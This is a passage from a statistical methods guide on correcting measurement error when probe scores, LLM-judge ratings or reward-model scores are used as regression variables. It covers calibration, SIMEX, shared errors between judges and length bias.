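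### Why trained scores shrink toward the average

Suppose a researcher trains a probe by least squares to predict X. If an item's activations carry little information about X, the probe learns to score the item close to the average of X, because that score has the smallest expected squared error.

Let V = X − W be what the probe misses. If V were related to W, multiplying every score by some constant would reduce the squared error, and training would already have done so. Hence Cov(V, W) = 0, which implies

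Cov(X, W) = Var(W)
Var(X) = Var(W) + Var(V).

The first equation implies that regressing X on W gives a slope of 1. We call such a score calibrated. The second equation implies that the scores vary less than the true values. Regressing W on X gives a slope, b, of Var(W)/Var(X), which is the share of X's variance that the probe explains. If that share is two thirds, items three units above the mean get scores averaging only two units above it. The error W − X is therefore correlated with X, so it isn't classical.

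Statisticians call it Berkson error when the truth scatters around the observed value in this way. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives an example in which people with no radon measurement receive the average for their area. If the averages are exact and radon varies equally within each area, this is pure Berkson error, which does not bias the slope in a simple linear regression. The same is true of a calibrated probe score:

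naive slope = Cov(W, Y)/Var(W) = β · Cov(W, X)/Var(W) = β,

as long as ε, the rest of the outcome, is unrelated to W. The error only costs precision. With 1,000 responses, an ε with variance 1 and β = 1, the standard error is 0.045, compared with 0.032 if the researcher had X itself.

People can produce the same kind of error. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, analysed data in which each recorded value is an optimal prediction of the true one. In the working-paper version (2000), they suggest that survey respondents who know they are unsure of a value may treat a question about it as a request for their best estimate. A judge prompted for a rating may do something similar.

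Ting notes that noisy inputs cause the shrinkage even when the labels are perfect and the training data are balanced, though people often blame noisy labels or a lack of training examples at the extremes.

The two kinds of error are closely related. In the earlier example, the judge's rating had a variance of 1.5 and a reliability of two thirds. If we multiply every rating by two thirds, we get the best linear prediction of X from the rating. The new score has a variance of two thirds and contains the same information, but its naive slope is β instead of 0.667β.

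This also gives researchers an alternative to the yes/no labels of the previous section. Suppose a probe outputs the probability that a response is a refusal, and this probability matches the actual refusal rate at every score, so that 30% of the responses that score 0.3 are refusals. A linear regression on the probability then recovers β, under the same condition on ε. Converting the probability to a yes/no label at a cutoff of 0.5 loses this advantage.

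### What SIMEX does to a calibrated score

Suppose Var(X) = 1 and a calibrated probe explains two thirds of that variance. The naive slope is already β, so the right error variance to give SIMEX is zero. A researcher who assumes classical error will probably choose one of two other values.

One is the probe's mean squared error on a test set, which is the figure that Yang and colleagues advise researchers to use. Here it is 1/3, and the exact correction multiplies the naive slope by

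(2/3)/(2/3 − 1/3) = 2.

The other is the variance of W among items with the same X, which is Var(W) − b²Var(X) = 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9. With this value, the exact correction multiplies the slope by 1.5. The table gives the results, as multiples of β, for probes of different accuracy. The naive slope is 1 in every row.

| Share of X's variance explained | Squared error, exact curve | Squared error, quadratic | Variance of W given X, exact curve |
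|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 0.667 | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 3.00 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | diverges | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | −2.00 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

If the probe explains half of the variance or less, its squared error is at least as large as the variance of its scores. The exact correction then diverges or changes sign, which would at least alert the researcher. The quadratic extrapolant instead returns a plausible coefficient that is about twice the true one.

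Comparing variances can catch this mistake. Under classical error, scores vary more than the true feature does. So if a probe's scores are in the same units as its labels and vary less than accurate labels do, the error can't be classical.

### Scores between the two extremes

Many scores are neither classical nor calibrated. A more general model is

W = a + bX + U,

where U now stands for the scatter of W around the line and is unrelated to X and ε. Classical error is the case where a = 0 and b = 1. If a researcher gives SIMEX the correct variance of U, the exact curve leads to

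Cov(W, Y)/(Var(W) − σ_U²) = bβσ_X²/(b²σ_X²) = β/b.

SIMEX removes the noise but not the compression by the factor b. It estimates the effect of a one-unit change in bX, which is a change of 1/b units in X. The calibrated probe above has b = 2/3, so its second correction gave 1.5β.

The naive slope can be too large or too small. If b is 0.5, σ_X² is 1 and σ_U² is 0.05, the naive slope is 0.5β/(0.25 + 0.05), or 1.67β, and SIMEX moves it further from β, to 2β. Keogh and White also warn that when error depends on the true value, it can bias a coefficient in either direction.

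Standardised scores are a common case. When a researcher divides the judge's ratings in the running example by their standard deviation, b becomes 0.816, the square root of the reliability, and exact SIMEX returns 1.22β. Jerzak and Jessee show how large the overshoot can be in real data. They used four factual questions to measure the political knowledge of 3,059 Americans and related it to the belief that voting is a duty. The naive slope was 0.419. They then used scores from half of the questions as an instrument for scores from the other half, which, like SIMEX, corrects for independent noise but not for rescaling. This gave 1.143, which is further than the naive slope from the 0.620 they obtained after also allowing for the rescaling. A model that estimated knowledge and the regression together gave a similar figure, 0.668.

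For reward models, b has no meaning until the researcher chooses a scale. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes b ten times as large. If X is quality in points on a human rating scale, b is the number of reward points per rating point, and the researcher needs human ratings to estimate it. The researcher can instead measure X in standard deviations of true quality. A third option is to keep raw reward points and define X as the error-free part of the score, which sets b to 1. The coefficient then describes one point of this reward model's score and should not be expected to match the coefficient for another model.

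### Testing for calibration and rescaling

A validation sample, in which the researcher knows both X and W, can settle which case applies. It supports two regressions:

- X on W. A slope of 1 means that the score is calibrated.
- W on X. The slope is b, and a slope of 1 with an intercept of zero is what classical error requires.

The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation between X and W, so a noisy score cannot pass both tests. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, call the first property forecast unbiasedness.

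If the score is calibrated and is the only regressor, the researcher should report the naive coefficient. Otherwise, the researcher should rescale as described earlier, replacing every score W with (W − a)/b and giving SIMEX the residual variance from the regression of W on X, divided by b².

For the calibrated probe, this multiplies the scores by 1.5 and gives an error variance of (2/9)/(4/9) = 0.5. This recovers the original ratings, and the exact correction takes their slope from 0.667β to β. Quadratic extrapolation raises it only to 0.90β, so rescaling and correcting an already calibrated score can make the answer slightly worse.

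With 200 labelled responses, the slope of X on W has a standard error of about 0.05 in this example. That sample is large enough to distinguish a calibrated probe from one with classical error, whose slope would be 0.67, but not from one whose slope is 0.95.

Random mistakes in the human labels make b too small, but they do not bias the regression of X on W, where the label is the outcome. With a single regressor and the exact curve, the error in b does not matter, because the residual variance is also wrong and the two errors cancel. The procedure then amounts to dividing the naive slope by the slope of X on W, which is the simplest form of regression calibration. The two errors no longer cancel when the model includes correlated controls, so the researcher needs a second label on part of the sample.

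### Calibration with control variables

A score that is calibrated on its own can stop being calibrated when another regressor enters the model. In the earlier example, the reward model rewards quality and ignores length, and the two correlate at 0.6. Multiplying the judge's ratings by two thirds calibrates them, so a regression of reward on the ratings alone gives the correct slope of 1. Adding length changes the coefficients to 0.84 for quality and 0.26 for length. The length coefficient should be 0, and it was also 0.26 with the original ratings, because rescaling a regressor changes only its own coefficient.

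Berkson error is harmless here only if V, the part of quality that the score misses, is unrelated to both the score and length. The calibration test therefore has to include the controls, so the researcher regresses X on W and length in the validation sample. The coefficient should be 1 on W and 0 on length, but in this example they are 0.84 and 0.26. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* similarly advises that, in studies of diet, the model predicting true intake should include all the important covariates, have a linear form and have residuals of constant variance. A probe may pass the test if its activations also encode length and training made use of that.

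If the score fails, rescaling it and then applying SIMEX works, provided that U is unrelated to length. The exact curve then gives coefficients of 1 for quality and 0 for length, and the quadratic gives the 0.81 and 0.11 from earlier. If the researcher skipped the rescaling and gave SIMEX the squared error of 1/3, the exact curve would give 2.46 for quality and −0.38 for length, and the researcher would wrongly report that the reward model penalises long responses.

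### When only part of the error is classical

Air pollution researchers have long dealt with mixtures of the two errors, because they rarely measure pollution at people's homes and instead predict it from monitors elsewhere. Alexeeff, Carroll and Coull (2015), in *Spatial measurement error and correction by spatial SIMEX in linear regression models*, split the prediction error into a Berkson part, which would remain even with the correct pollution model, and a classical part, which arises because the fitted model differs from the correct one. Only the classical part causes bias in large samples, so they add noise that imitates it, including its correlation between nearby places.

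In their simulations, the fitted pollution model left out a relevant variable, and the naive coefficient had a bias of −0.200. They estimated the total error from held-out monitors and tried several assumptions about how much of it was classical:

| Share of error assumed classical | Bias, linear | Bias, quadratic | Mean squared error, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (no correction) | −0.200 | −0.200 | 0.072 |
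| 50% | −0.112 | −0.058 | 0.064 |
| 80% | −0.076 | 0.028 | 0.087 |
| 90% | −0.075 | 0.044 | 0.097 |
| 100% | −0.068 | 0.067 | 0.108 |

Every version reduced the bias, but treating all the error as classical made the quadratic extrapolant overcorrect. The overcorrection was modest because most of the error in these simulations was classical, whereas most of a well-trained probe's error may be Berkson. The quadratic's extra variance outweighed its lower bias in three of the four cases, while the linear extrapolant had a mean squared error of about 0.05 throughout.

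Alexeeff and colleagues then applied the method to 70,340 births in Massachusetts, assuming that 80% of the error was classical. The correction moved the estimated change in birthweight from −5.04 to −7.90 grams for each additional microgram per cubic metre of fine particles in the second trimester. The confidence interval narrowed from about 6 grams to 0.6, which is implausible for a corrected estimate. Their bootstrap resampled the monitors but not the births, so the interval probably omits most of the sampling error.

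They varied the classical share because they thought held-out data reveal the total error but not its composition. The prediction errors alone don't reveal the composition, but if W is a calibrated prediction plus independent noise, the variance of the noise is Var(W) − Cov(W, X). A researcher can calculate this from any validation sample that resembles the main data. A random sample of labelled responses meets that condition, though held-out monitors may not resemble people's homes. For a calibrated score the formula gives zero. A negative value means that the scores have shrunk too far, which adding noise can't fix.

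A judge with random output can produce exactly this mixture. Suppose a judge's average rating over many runs is a calibrated prediction with variance 2/3, and each run adds noise with variance 1/3. A regression on single ratings gives 0.67β. SIMEX needs the variance of the added noise without the Berkson part. Replicates provide this value, 1/3, and the exact correction then returns β. Comparing single ratings with accurate human labels gives a mean squared error of 2/3, and using that as the noise variance returns 2β. In this case, a researcher who takes only the squared error from the validation sample gets a worse correction than one who uses replicates.

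The replicates can't show whether the judge's average is calibrated. *When Predictions Become Regressors* explicitly makes a similar assumption. Its correction treats the error as averaging zero given the text, so it estimates the coefficient on the model's average output. Unless that average is calibrated, this coefficient differs from the coefficient on the feature a human would label.

### Why calibration may not carry over to new data

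Calibration depends on how much the true feature varies. Suppose the researcher applies the calibrated score from the running example to responses from a single strong model, where σ_X² is 0.25 instead of 1. The noise is unchanged but the true feature varies less, so the original calibration shrinks the scores too little. The slope of X on W drops to 0.5, and the naive slope is 0.5β. Half of the variance in the scores is now classical noise. If the true feature instead varies more, with σ_X² at 4, the calibration shrinks the scores too much and the naive slope is 1.33β.

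The slope b of W on X is 2/3 in both datasets, and the variance of W given X is 2/9 in both. A researcher can therefore take b and the residual variance from the old validation sample, rescale, and correct. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* explains this advantage with an idealised radiation meter, which suits any population because its classical errors do not depend on who else is in the study. Carroll and Ruppert (2002) call the assumption that an error's properties carry over from one dataset to another transportability. This assumption can also fail for b. For example, a probe that partly detects technical vocabulary may have a different b on responses about cooking.

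In *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning*, Jakob and Heinrich (2026) used tweets to predict average years of schooling in Mexican municipalities and US counties. The predictions explained 70% of the variance in Mexico and 65% in the US when randomly chosen areas were held out, but only 57% and 59% when whole states were held out. Error estimates from familiar states were therefore too optimistic for unfamiliar ones, although the lower accuracy does not prove that the predictions were miscalibrated. The safest course is to label some responses from the dataset used in the regression.

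Calibration can also hide differences between items. Economists often estimate how much each teacher or school raises test scores, then shrink the noisier estimates more strongly toward the average (empirical Bayes). Chen and colleagues show that, contrary to what many economists believed, using the shrunken estimates as regressors removes attenuation only if the amount of shrinkage is unrelated to the outcome once the true value is known. In their simulations, some calibrated to real data, regressions on shrunken estimates could be severely biased.

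A probe that measures quality more accurately in long responses than in short ones could have this problem. Suppose its scores are calibrated in both groups, but they match quality perfectly in long responses and explain only half the variance in quality in short ones. Quality raises the outcome by 1 per unit in long responses and by 0.5 in short ones. If the groups are the same size and quality has the same distribution in each, a regression on true quality gives the average, 0.75. A regression on the probe's scores gives 0.83, because the scores vary more among long responses, so those responses get more weight.

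Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, also advise against using shrunken estimates as regressors, although Hull co-wrote a 2023 paper that recommended it. Their data on schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, show that the amount of shrinkage can be related to the true effect. Among elementary schools, the variance of the shrunken estimates was 21% below that of the true effects, about what the average shrinkage would imply. Among middle schools, it was 40% below, rather than the 6% implied by the average shrinkage, because some of the worst schools also had the noisiest estimates. Chen and colleagues recommend going back to the unshrunken estimates and subtracting their average error variance from Var(W), which is the exact classical correction. This gives 0.75 in the example with long and short responses.

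### When the same score is also an outcome

Shrinkage has the opposite effect when the score is the outcome. If W = a + bX + U replaces X as the outcome in a regression, and U is unrelated to the regressors, every slope is b times its true value. Hyslop and Imbens found this bias toward zero for optimal predictions, and *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) derives the same factor for outcomes predicted by least squares. With the calibrated probe, a true difference of 3 points between two groups of responses would appear as 2.

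Jakob and Heinrich removed the bias by penalising their model during training for average errors within each fifth of the schooling distribution, so that it no longer overpredicted low values and underpredicted high ones. Regressions with predicted schooling as the outcome then closely matched those with actual schooling, but using the predictions as a regressor still gave biased results. In theory, this happens because raising b to 1 gives the scores the extra variance of classical error, which pushes the slope of X on W below 1.

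Their original predictions also gave biased coefficients when used as a regressor, which would not happen with calibrated scores and an unrelated ε. The outcomes in these tests were local wealth and income. Features such as the number of Twitter users probably reflect wealth directly as well as through schooling, and no rescaling can correct for that.

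## When the error is related to the outcome or shared between measurements

Jakob and Heinrich's predictions of schooling probably had differential error, which is related to the outcome even among items with the same true feature. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) gives an example from the Perspective API, a widely used classifier of toxic comments. On 448,000 comments from news sites, the classifier agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. But it wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed someone's race or ethnicity, and its errors had a correlation of 0.121 with such disclosures. This correlation was enough to change the results of a regression that predicted disclosure from toxicity and likes. A researcher who used the classifier's labels instead of the human ones could miss a direct relationship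 between likes and disclosure.

### What SIMEX does to a false effect

Suppose that W = X + U, with U unrelated to X as before, but that U has a covariance of c with ε, the part of the outcome that X does not explain. Classical error requires c to be zero. If it isn't, the naive slope is

(βσ_X² + c)/(σ_X² + σ_U²).

The noise that SIMEX adds comes from a random number generator, so it is unrelated to the outcome. It increases the denominator but leaves c in the numerator at every noise level. At ζ = −1 the denominator is σ_X², and exact SIMEX returns

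β + c/σ_X².

When β = 0, σ_X² = 1, σ_U² = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the feature has no effect, but the naive slope is 0.13, and SIMEX increases this false effect to 0.20. With 1,000 responses and an ε with variance 1, the naive slope is about 5 standard errors from zero. The table gives other cases with the same variances.

| True slope β | Covariance c | Naive slope | Exact SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
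| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.07 | −0.10 |

When β is 1 and c is 0.5, attenuation and differential error cancel, so the naive slope is correct and SIMEX makes it wrong. In the last row the naive slope has the wrong sign. SIMEX can't fix this, because with one regressor it multiplies the slope by a positive number. TeBlunthuis and colleagues produced such a reversal in a simulation with a classifier that was 74% accurate. Its predictions had a correlation of only −0.17 with the part of the outcome that the regressors did not explain. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that labels from language models can reverse signs in the same way.

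SIMEX could remove c if the added noise imitated it. *A double SIMEX approach for bivariate random-effects meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the method extends to errors in both the outcome and the regressors, as long as the researcher can simulate them. If the noise added to W and Y at level ζ has covariance ζc, the total covariance is (1 + ζ)c, which is zero at ζ = −1. For linear regression the exact result is

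(Cov(W, Y) − c)/(Var(W) − σ_U²).

This requires a value for c. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* can treat the covariance of the errors in each medical study as known, but researchers who use judges or probes rarely know it. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, found very little work on SIMEX with errors in several variables, and they doubt it is worth developing further.

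### How the errors become related

The simplest way to get a differential error is to have one judge rate both the attribute and the outcome, as in Ivey and colleagues' study of interview answers. Suppose a judge rates how clear and how useful each answer is, and some irrelevant feature of an answer raises both ratings. If this shared error has a variance of 0.2 and adds equally to both ratings, c is 0.2. Clarity will then seem to predict usefulness even if the two are unrelated. Asking for the ratings in separate calls removes shared errors that vary from call to call, but not the judge's consistent biases.

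A judge may also expect clear answers to be useful and rate them accordingly. Some evidence suggests that language models exaggerate expected relationships. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a comparison with 156 published experiments. Language models playing the participants produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Expectations may not be the whole explanation, because simulated participants may also vary less than real ones, which would make small effects easier to detect.

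Using two different systems does not prevent shared error if both have the same biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models favour longer responses, as language-model judges do. Suppose a researcher regresses a reward score on a judge's rating of quality, and both rise by 0.45 for each standard deviation of length, for reasons unrelated to quality. Then c is 0.45², or about 0.2. Other features of style can have the same effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* studies paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length.

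A probe's training labels can cause its error to be related to the outcome. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, and trains a probe on transcripts a judge has labelled for recognition. If the judge saw the model's replies, it may have treated refusals as a sign of recognition. The probe will then partly learn to predict refusals, and its score will be related to refusals even if recognition has no effect on them. Hiding the replies from the judge prevents this.

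Two scores from the same training run can also share errors. A reward score and the score from a probe on the reward model's activations both come from the same internal representation. If that representation does not separate a confident tone from expertise, both scores will be too high for confident responses.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that a classifier can influence the behaviour it measures, for example when a forum uses Perspective to moderate comments. Reward models do this by design, since a language model trained on their scores learns to write responses with the features they overrate. If a researcher then measures the quality of those responses with the same reward model, its errors are related to everything else that the training changed.

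### Why replicates do not reveal shared error

Shared error is a problem even if it is unrelated to the outcome, because replicates do not reveal it. Suppose a judge's total error variance of 0.5 consists of 0.2 that varies independently between runs and 0.3 that is the same in every run. With σ_X² = 1, two runs correlate at 1.3/1.5 = 0.87, so the ratings look more reliable than they are (the true reliability is 0.67). The variance within each response gives a σ̂_U² of 0.2, and the exact correction returns

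0.667β × 1.5/(1.5 − 0.2) = 0.77β.

Averaging more ratings leads to the same limit. The slope on the average of K ratings is β/(1 + 0.3 + 0.2/K), which is 0.67β for one rating, 0.74β for four, and approaches 0.77β as K grows.

If the shared part of the error is also related to the outcome, averaging more ratings makes a false effect larger. With β = 0 and c = 0.2, the slope rises from 0.13 with one rating to 0.15 with an unlimited number, because averaging removes only the independent noise that was shrinking the slope toward zero.

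Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they have no gold standard. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* warns that an average of replicates is not an adequate substitute for one. It often recommends measurements by different observers over repeat measurements by the same observer, because researchers can keep observers from seeing each other's results. Researchers can also keep language models from seeing each other's results, but the models will still have learned from similar data.

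### How strongly judges' errors correlate

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges systematically inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. When a judge and another model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of judges,

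n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ̄),

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and with this correlation no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. The errors of ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, correlated at 0.21 on average. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges trained in the same way from different random seeds. It was highest, at 0.56, for three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Item difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because the average correlation between frontier judges on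 this dataset hardly changed after adjusting for how difficult each item was for the open-weight models.

The next table shows how these correlations would affect SIMEX. It assumes that ratings behave like these right-or-wrong verdicts, that each judge's error variance is 0.5, and that the researcher estimates the noise by treating the judges as replicates. The shared variance is then 0.5ρ̄, and the exact correction gives a slope of 1/(1 + 0.5ρ̄) when the true slope is 1.

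| Judges | Source | Error correlation | Corrected slope (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier and one open-weight | Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Ten open-weight | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Nine from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.78 |

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges' errors were correlated with those of decision models, a different type of judge that resembles a reward model. For one decision model, this was true on six of seven sets of ordered ratings. Some of the apparent overlap may come from wrong human labels, because every judge that gets a mislabeled item right appears to make the same mistake.

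Statistical models of several judges' scores can separate some of the shared error from quality. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as a mixture of true quality and hidden factors, such as verbosity, that affect many judges at once. On 12 benchmarks, this method reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8%. But it needs a rule for deciding which factor is quality, and by default it chooses the one that explains the most shared variation. If the judges agree more about verbosity than about quality, the default rule picks the wrong factor. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings in such cases.

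### Reward models with a common base

Researchers sometimes score responses with several reward models and treat the scores as replicates. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran an early test of how independent such scores are. They trained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

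For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest models were all about 71% accurate. When two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained copy and 40% of the time if they didn't. Since the models had the same preference data and similar accuracy, the extra agreement probably reflects shared errors.

The scores of the chosen summaries give a better idea of the size of these errors. When one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models from other pretrained copies gave the same summaries an average of 2.35, and models from the same copy as the first gave them 2.63. If we take 2.35 as the fairest estimate, the models from the same copy shared about half of the first model's overrating.

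Even 2.35 may be too high, because some errors were common to all the copies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to maximise the average score of five reward models from different copies. About half of its answers became lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the preference data. A summariser trained the same way doubled the length of its summaries. All five reward models scored these changes as improvements, so a researcher who used them as replicates would mistake the shared error for part of the true feature.

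Later studies differ on where shared preferences come from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in the values that reward models favour back to their base models, Llama and Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same source and amount of preference data. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how often a model prefers a response because of the words placed before it. The base models had distinct preferences, but the reward models trained from them all converged on similar ones. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different biases. It is safest for a researcher choosing replicates to assume that two reward models share errors if they have the same base model or the same preference data.

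### Comparing the errors with the outcome

The most direct check for differential error uses a validation sample that includes the outcome. The researcher regresses W on X and keeps the residuals, which are the errors after allowing for any rescaling. The researcher then regresses Y on X, the residuals and any controls. If the error is not differential, the coefficient on the residuals should be about zero.

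In the opening example, this coefficient would be c/σ_U² = 0.4. With 200 labelled responses its standard error is about 0.10, so the check would almost certainly detect the problem. With 50 responses the standard error is 0.19, and the check could easily miss it. Even 200 responses are too few to detect a c of 0.05, which would bias the corrected slope by 0.05. When the check finds differential error, SIMEX is the wrong method. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recovered the true coefficient in their simulation with multiple imputation and with maximum likelihood, which can both let the errors depend on the outcome.

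Random mistakes in the labels can cause a false alarm. Suppose β = 1, the label's error variance is 0.25, and the judge's error is purely classical. The judge's rating contains information about X that the label lacks, so it helps to predict the outcome, and its coefficient is 0.29 instead of zero.

The check also can't detect an error that the human labels share. If people, the judge and the reward model all overrate long responses by the same amount, the error cancels when the researcher compares the judge with the labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that length is a dominant style factor in how people vote on chatbot responses, and that human annotators systematically reward sycophancy.

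Shared errors make some published results hard to interpret. In *Play Favorites* (2025), LLM judges gave longer responses higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores. The judges may have favoured length only when it improved the response, or the human raters may also have been biased towards longer responses. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) analysed a different dataset, MT-Bench, and concluded that judges preferred longer responses regardless of quality. It also found that a GPT-4 judge favoured models from its own provider.

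Replacing the human labels with ratings from a stronger judge would not solve this. *Play Favorites* rejects this option as circular, and the stronger judge may share the errors that the check is supposed to find.

### Using different judges for the two sides

A researcher without labels can have one judge rate the attribute and another rate the outcome. This removes errors specific to one judge from c, but c still equals the correlation between the two judges' errors times the product of the errors' standard deviations. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies. With error variances of 0.5, this gives a c of 0.21, as large as in the opening example. They measured the correlation for two judges answering the same question, and it may be different when one judge rates clarity and the other usefulness.

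A frontier judge and an open-weight judge are a better pair, as their errors correlated at only 0.07. The open-weight judges averaged 66% accuracy, compared with 89% for the frontier judges on the same items, so it makes sense to use the weaker judge for the outcome, where independent noise does not bias the slope in a linear regression. If its error variance is 1, c is 0.07 × √(0.5 × 1), or about 0.05.

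Running the regression twice can also help detect shared error, once with the same judge rating both the input and the outcome, and once with a second judge rating the outcome. If the coefficient drops sharply with the second judge, shared error probably inflated the original estimate. If it stays the same, the effect may be real, or both judges may have the same bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors even between different types of judge from different vendors, so this check can't rule out shared error.

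### Adding length and style to the regression

If two scores share a known preference, the researcher can include its cause as a regressor. Let L be length in standard deviations, and suppose that

W = X + δL + u
Y = βX + γL + e,

where u and e are independent noise, δ is the judge's bias towards length and γ is the reward model's. In the example with δ = γ = 0.45 and β = 0, adding length reduces the coefficient on W from 0.13 to zero, as it should.

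The error variance given to SIMEX must then leave out the part due to length. Length accounts for 0.2 of the total error variance of 0.5, so the correct value is 0.3. If β is 1 and length is unrelated to quality, entering 0.5 gives a corrected coefficient of 1.25. With a validation sample, the researcher can regress W on X and length and use the variance of the residuals.

Substituting W − δL − u for X in the second equation gives a corrected coefficient on length of γ − βδ. If β is 1, this coefficient measures only how much more the reward model favours length than the judge does. When both favour length equally, it is zero, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the reward model ignores length. Estimating γ itself again requires labels without the judge's length bias.

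Another approach removes the length bias from the scores beforehand. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it, which improved the accuracy of 33 reward models on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. This assumption does little harm when the score is a regressor, since subtracting a straight-line trend gives the same coefficient as including length as a control, but it matters when the score is the outcome. If a reward model's score depends only on quality, and standardized quality and length correlate at 0.6, the adjustment subtracts 0.6 times length from every score. A regression of the adjusted score on quality then has a slope of 0.64 instead of 1.

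An adjustment estimated on one dataset can also fail on another. *One Bias After Another* used a probe to remove the length bias from several reward models and then tested them on unfamiliar data. For one Llama-based model, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Including length in the regression avoids this problem, because the coefficient for length is estimated from the data being analysed.

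Controls can only remove biases that someone has measured. Length, paragraph breaks and bold text are easy to count, but *Reward Bias Substitution* also lists preferences for overconfidence, agreement with the user and invented supporting details, which are much harder to measure. A judge could rate these features, but its errors may be correlated with the errors in the other scores.

### How much shared error would explain the result

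Without a validation sample, researchers can still ask how large c would have to be to explain the whole effect. Shaw and Shepherd recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis when no data on the errors exist. Nab and Groenwold describe a sensitivity analysis for random error, but it varies only σ_U² and so assumes that c is zero.

The corrected slope is β + c/σ_X², so if the true slope β is zero, c must equal the corrected slope times σ_X². In the opening example, where the corrected slope is 0.20 and σ_X² is 1, c would have to be 0.2. If the attribute and the outcome are both ratings with an error variance of 0.5, their errors would need a correlation of 0.4. Frontier judges from different companies reach this level, so shared errors could account for the entire slope. With the same error variances, a corrected slope of 0.6 would need a correlation of 1.2, which is impossible, so shared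 rating errors could explain only part of that slope.

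## Correcting the direction of a probe trained on noisy activations

The regressions so far had one noisy input. When a researcher trains a linear probe, every activation is an input, and there can be thousands of them. This is setting (c) of the first section, in which typos, wording and other irrelevant features of a text disturb the activations that the probe reads. The symbols now stand for lists of numbers, with one entry per activation. We can take X to be a text's average activations over all its paraphrases, W the activations for the version in the dataset, and U the difference. Σ_X and Σ_U are the covariance matrices of X and U, and β is the list of true weights. With classical error and a large sample, least squares gives

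naive weights = (Σ_X + Σ_U)⁻¹ Σ_X β.

With a single activation, this is ρβ, as before. With several activations, each combination of them has its own reliability. The weights therefore shrink by different amounts, which changes the probe's direction.

Suppose two uncorrelated activations have true variances of 4 and 0.25, the noise has a variance of 0.25 in each, and the true weights are (1, 1). The naive weights are 4/4.25 = 0.94 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.50, which turns the direction by 17 degrees towards the activation that varies more. The angle would be the same with 500 activations of each variance, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. The direction is guaranteed to stay the same only if the noise covariance Σ_U is a multiple of the true activation covariance Σ_X, in which case every weight shrinks by the same factor.

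A monitor that will read equally noisy activations should keep the naive weights, for the reasons given earlier. The angle matters when a researcher uses the direction itself, for instance by comparing it with another probe's direction or adding it to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour.

SIMEX works as before, except that the noise added to each item at level ζ is a random vector with covariance ζΣ_U, as in *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions*. In the example, the quadratic extrapolant gives weights of 1.00 and 0.75, which leaves the direction 8 degrees off.

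Σ_U is much harder to estimate than a single variance. Given two paraphrases of each of N texts, with activations W_i1 and W_i2, the estimate is

Σ̂_U = (1/2N) Σ_i (W_i1 − W_i2)(W_i1 − W_i2)ᵀ.

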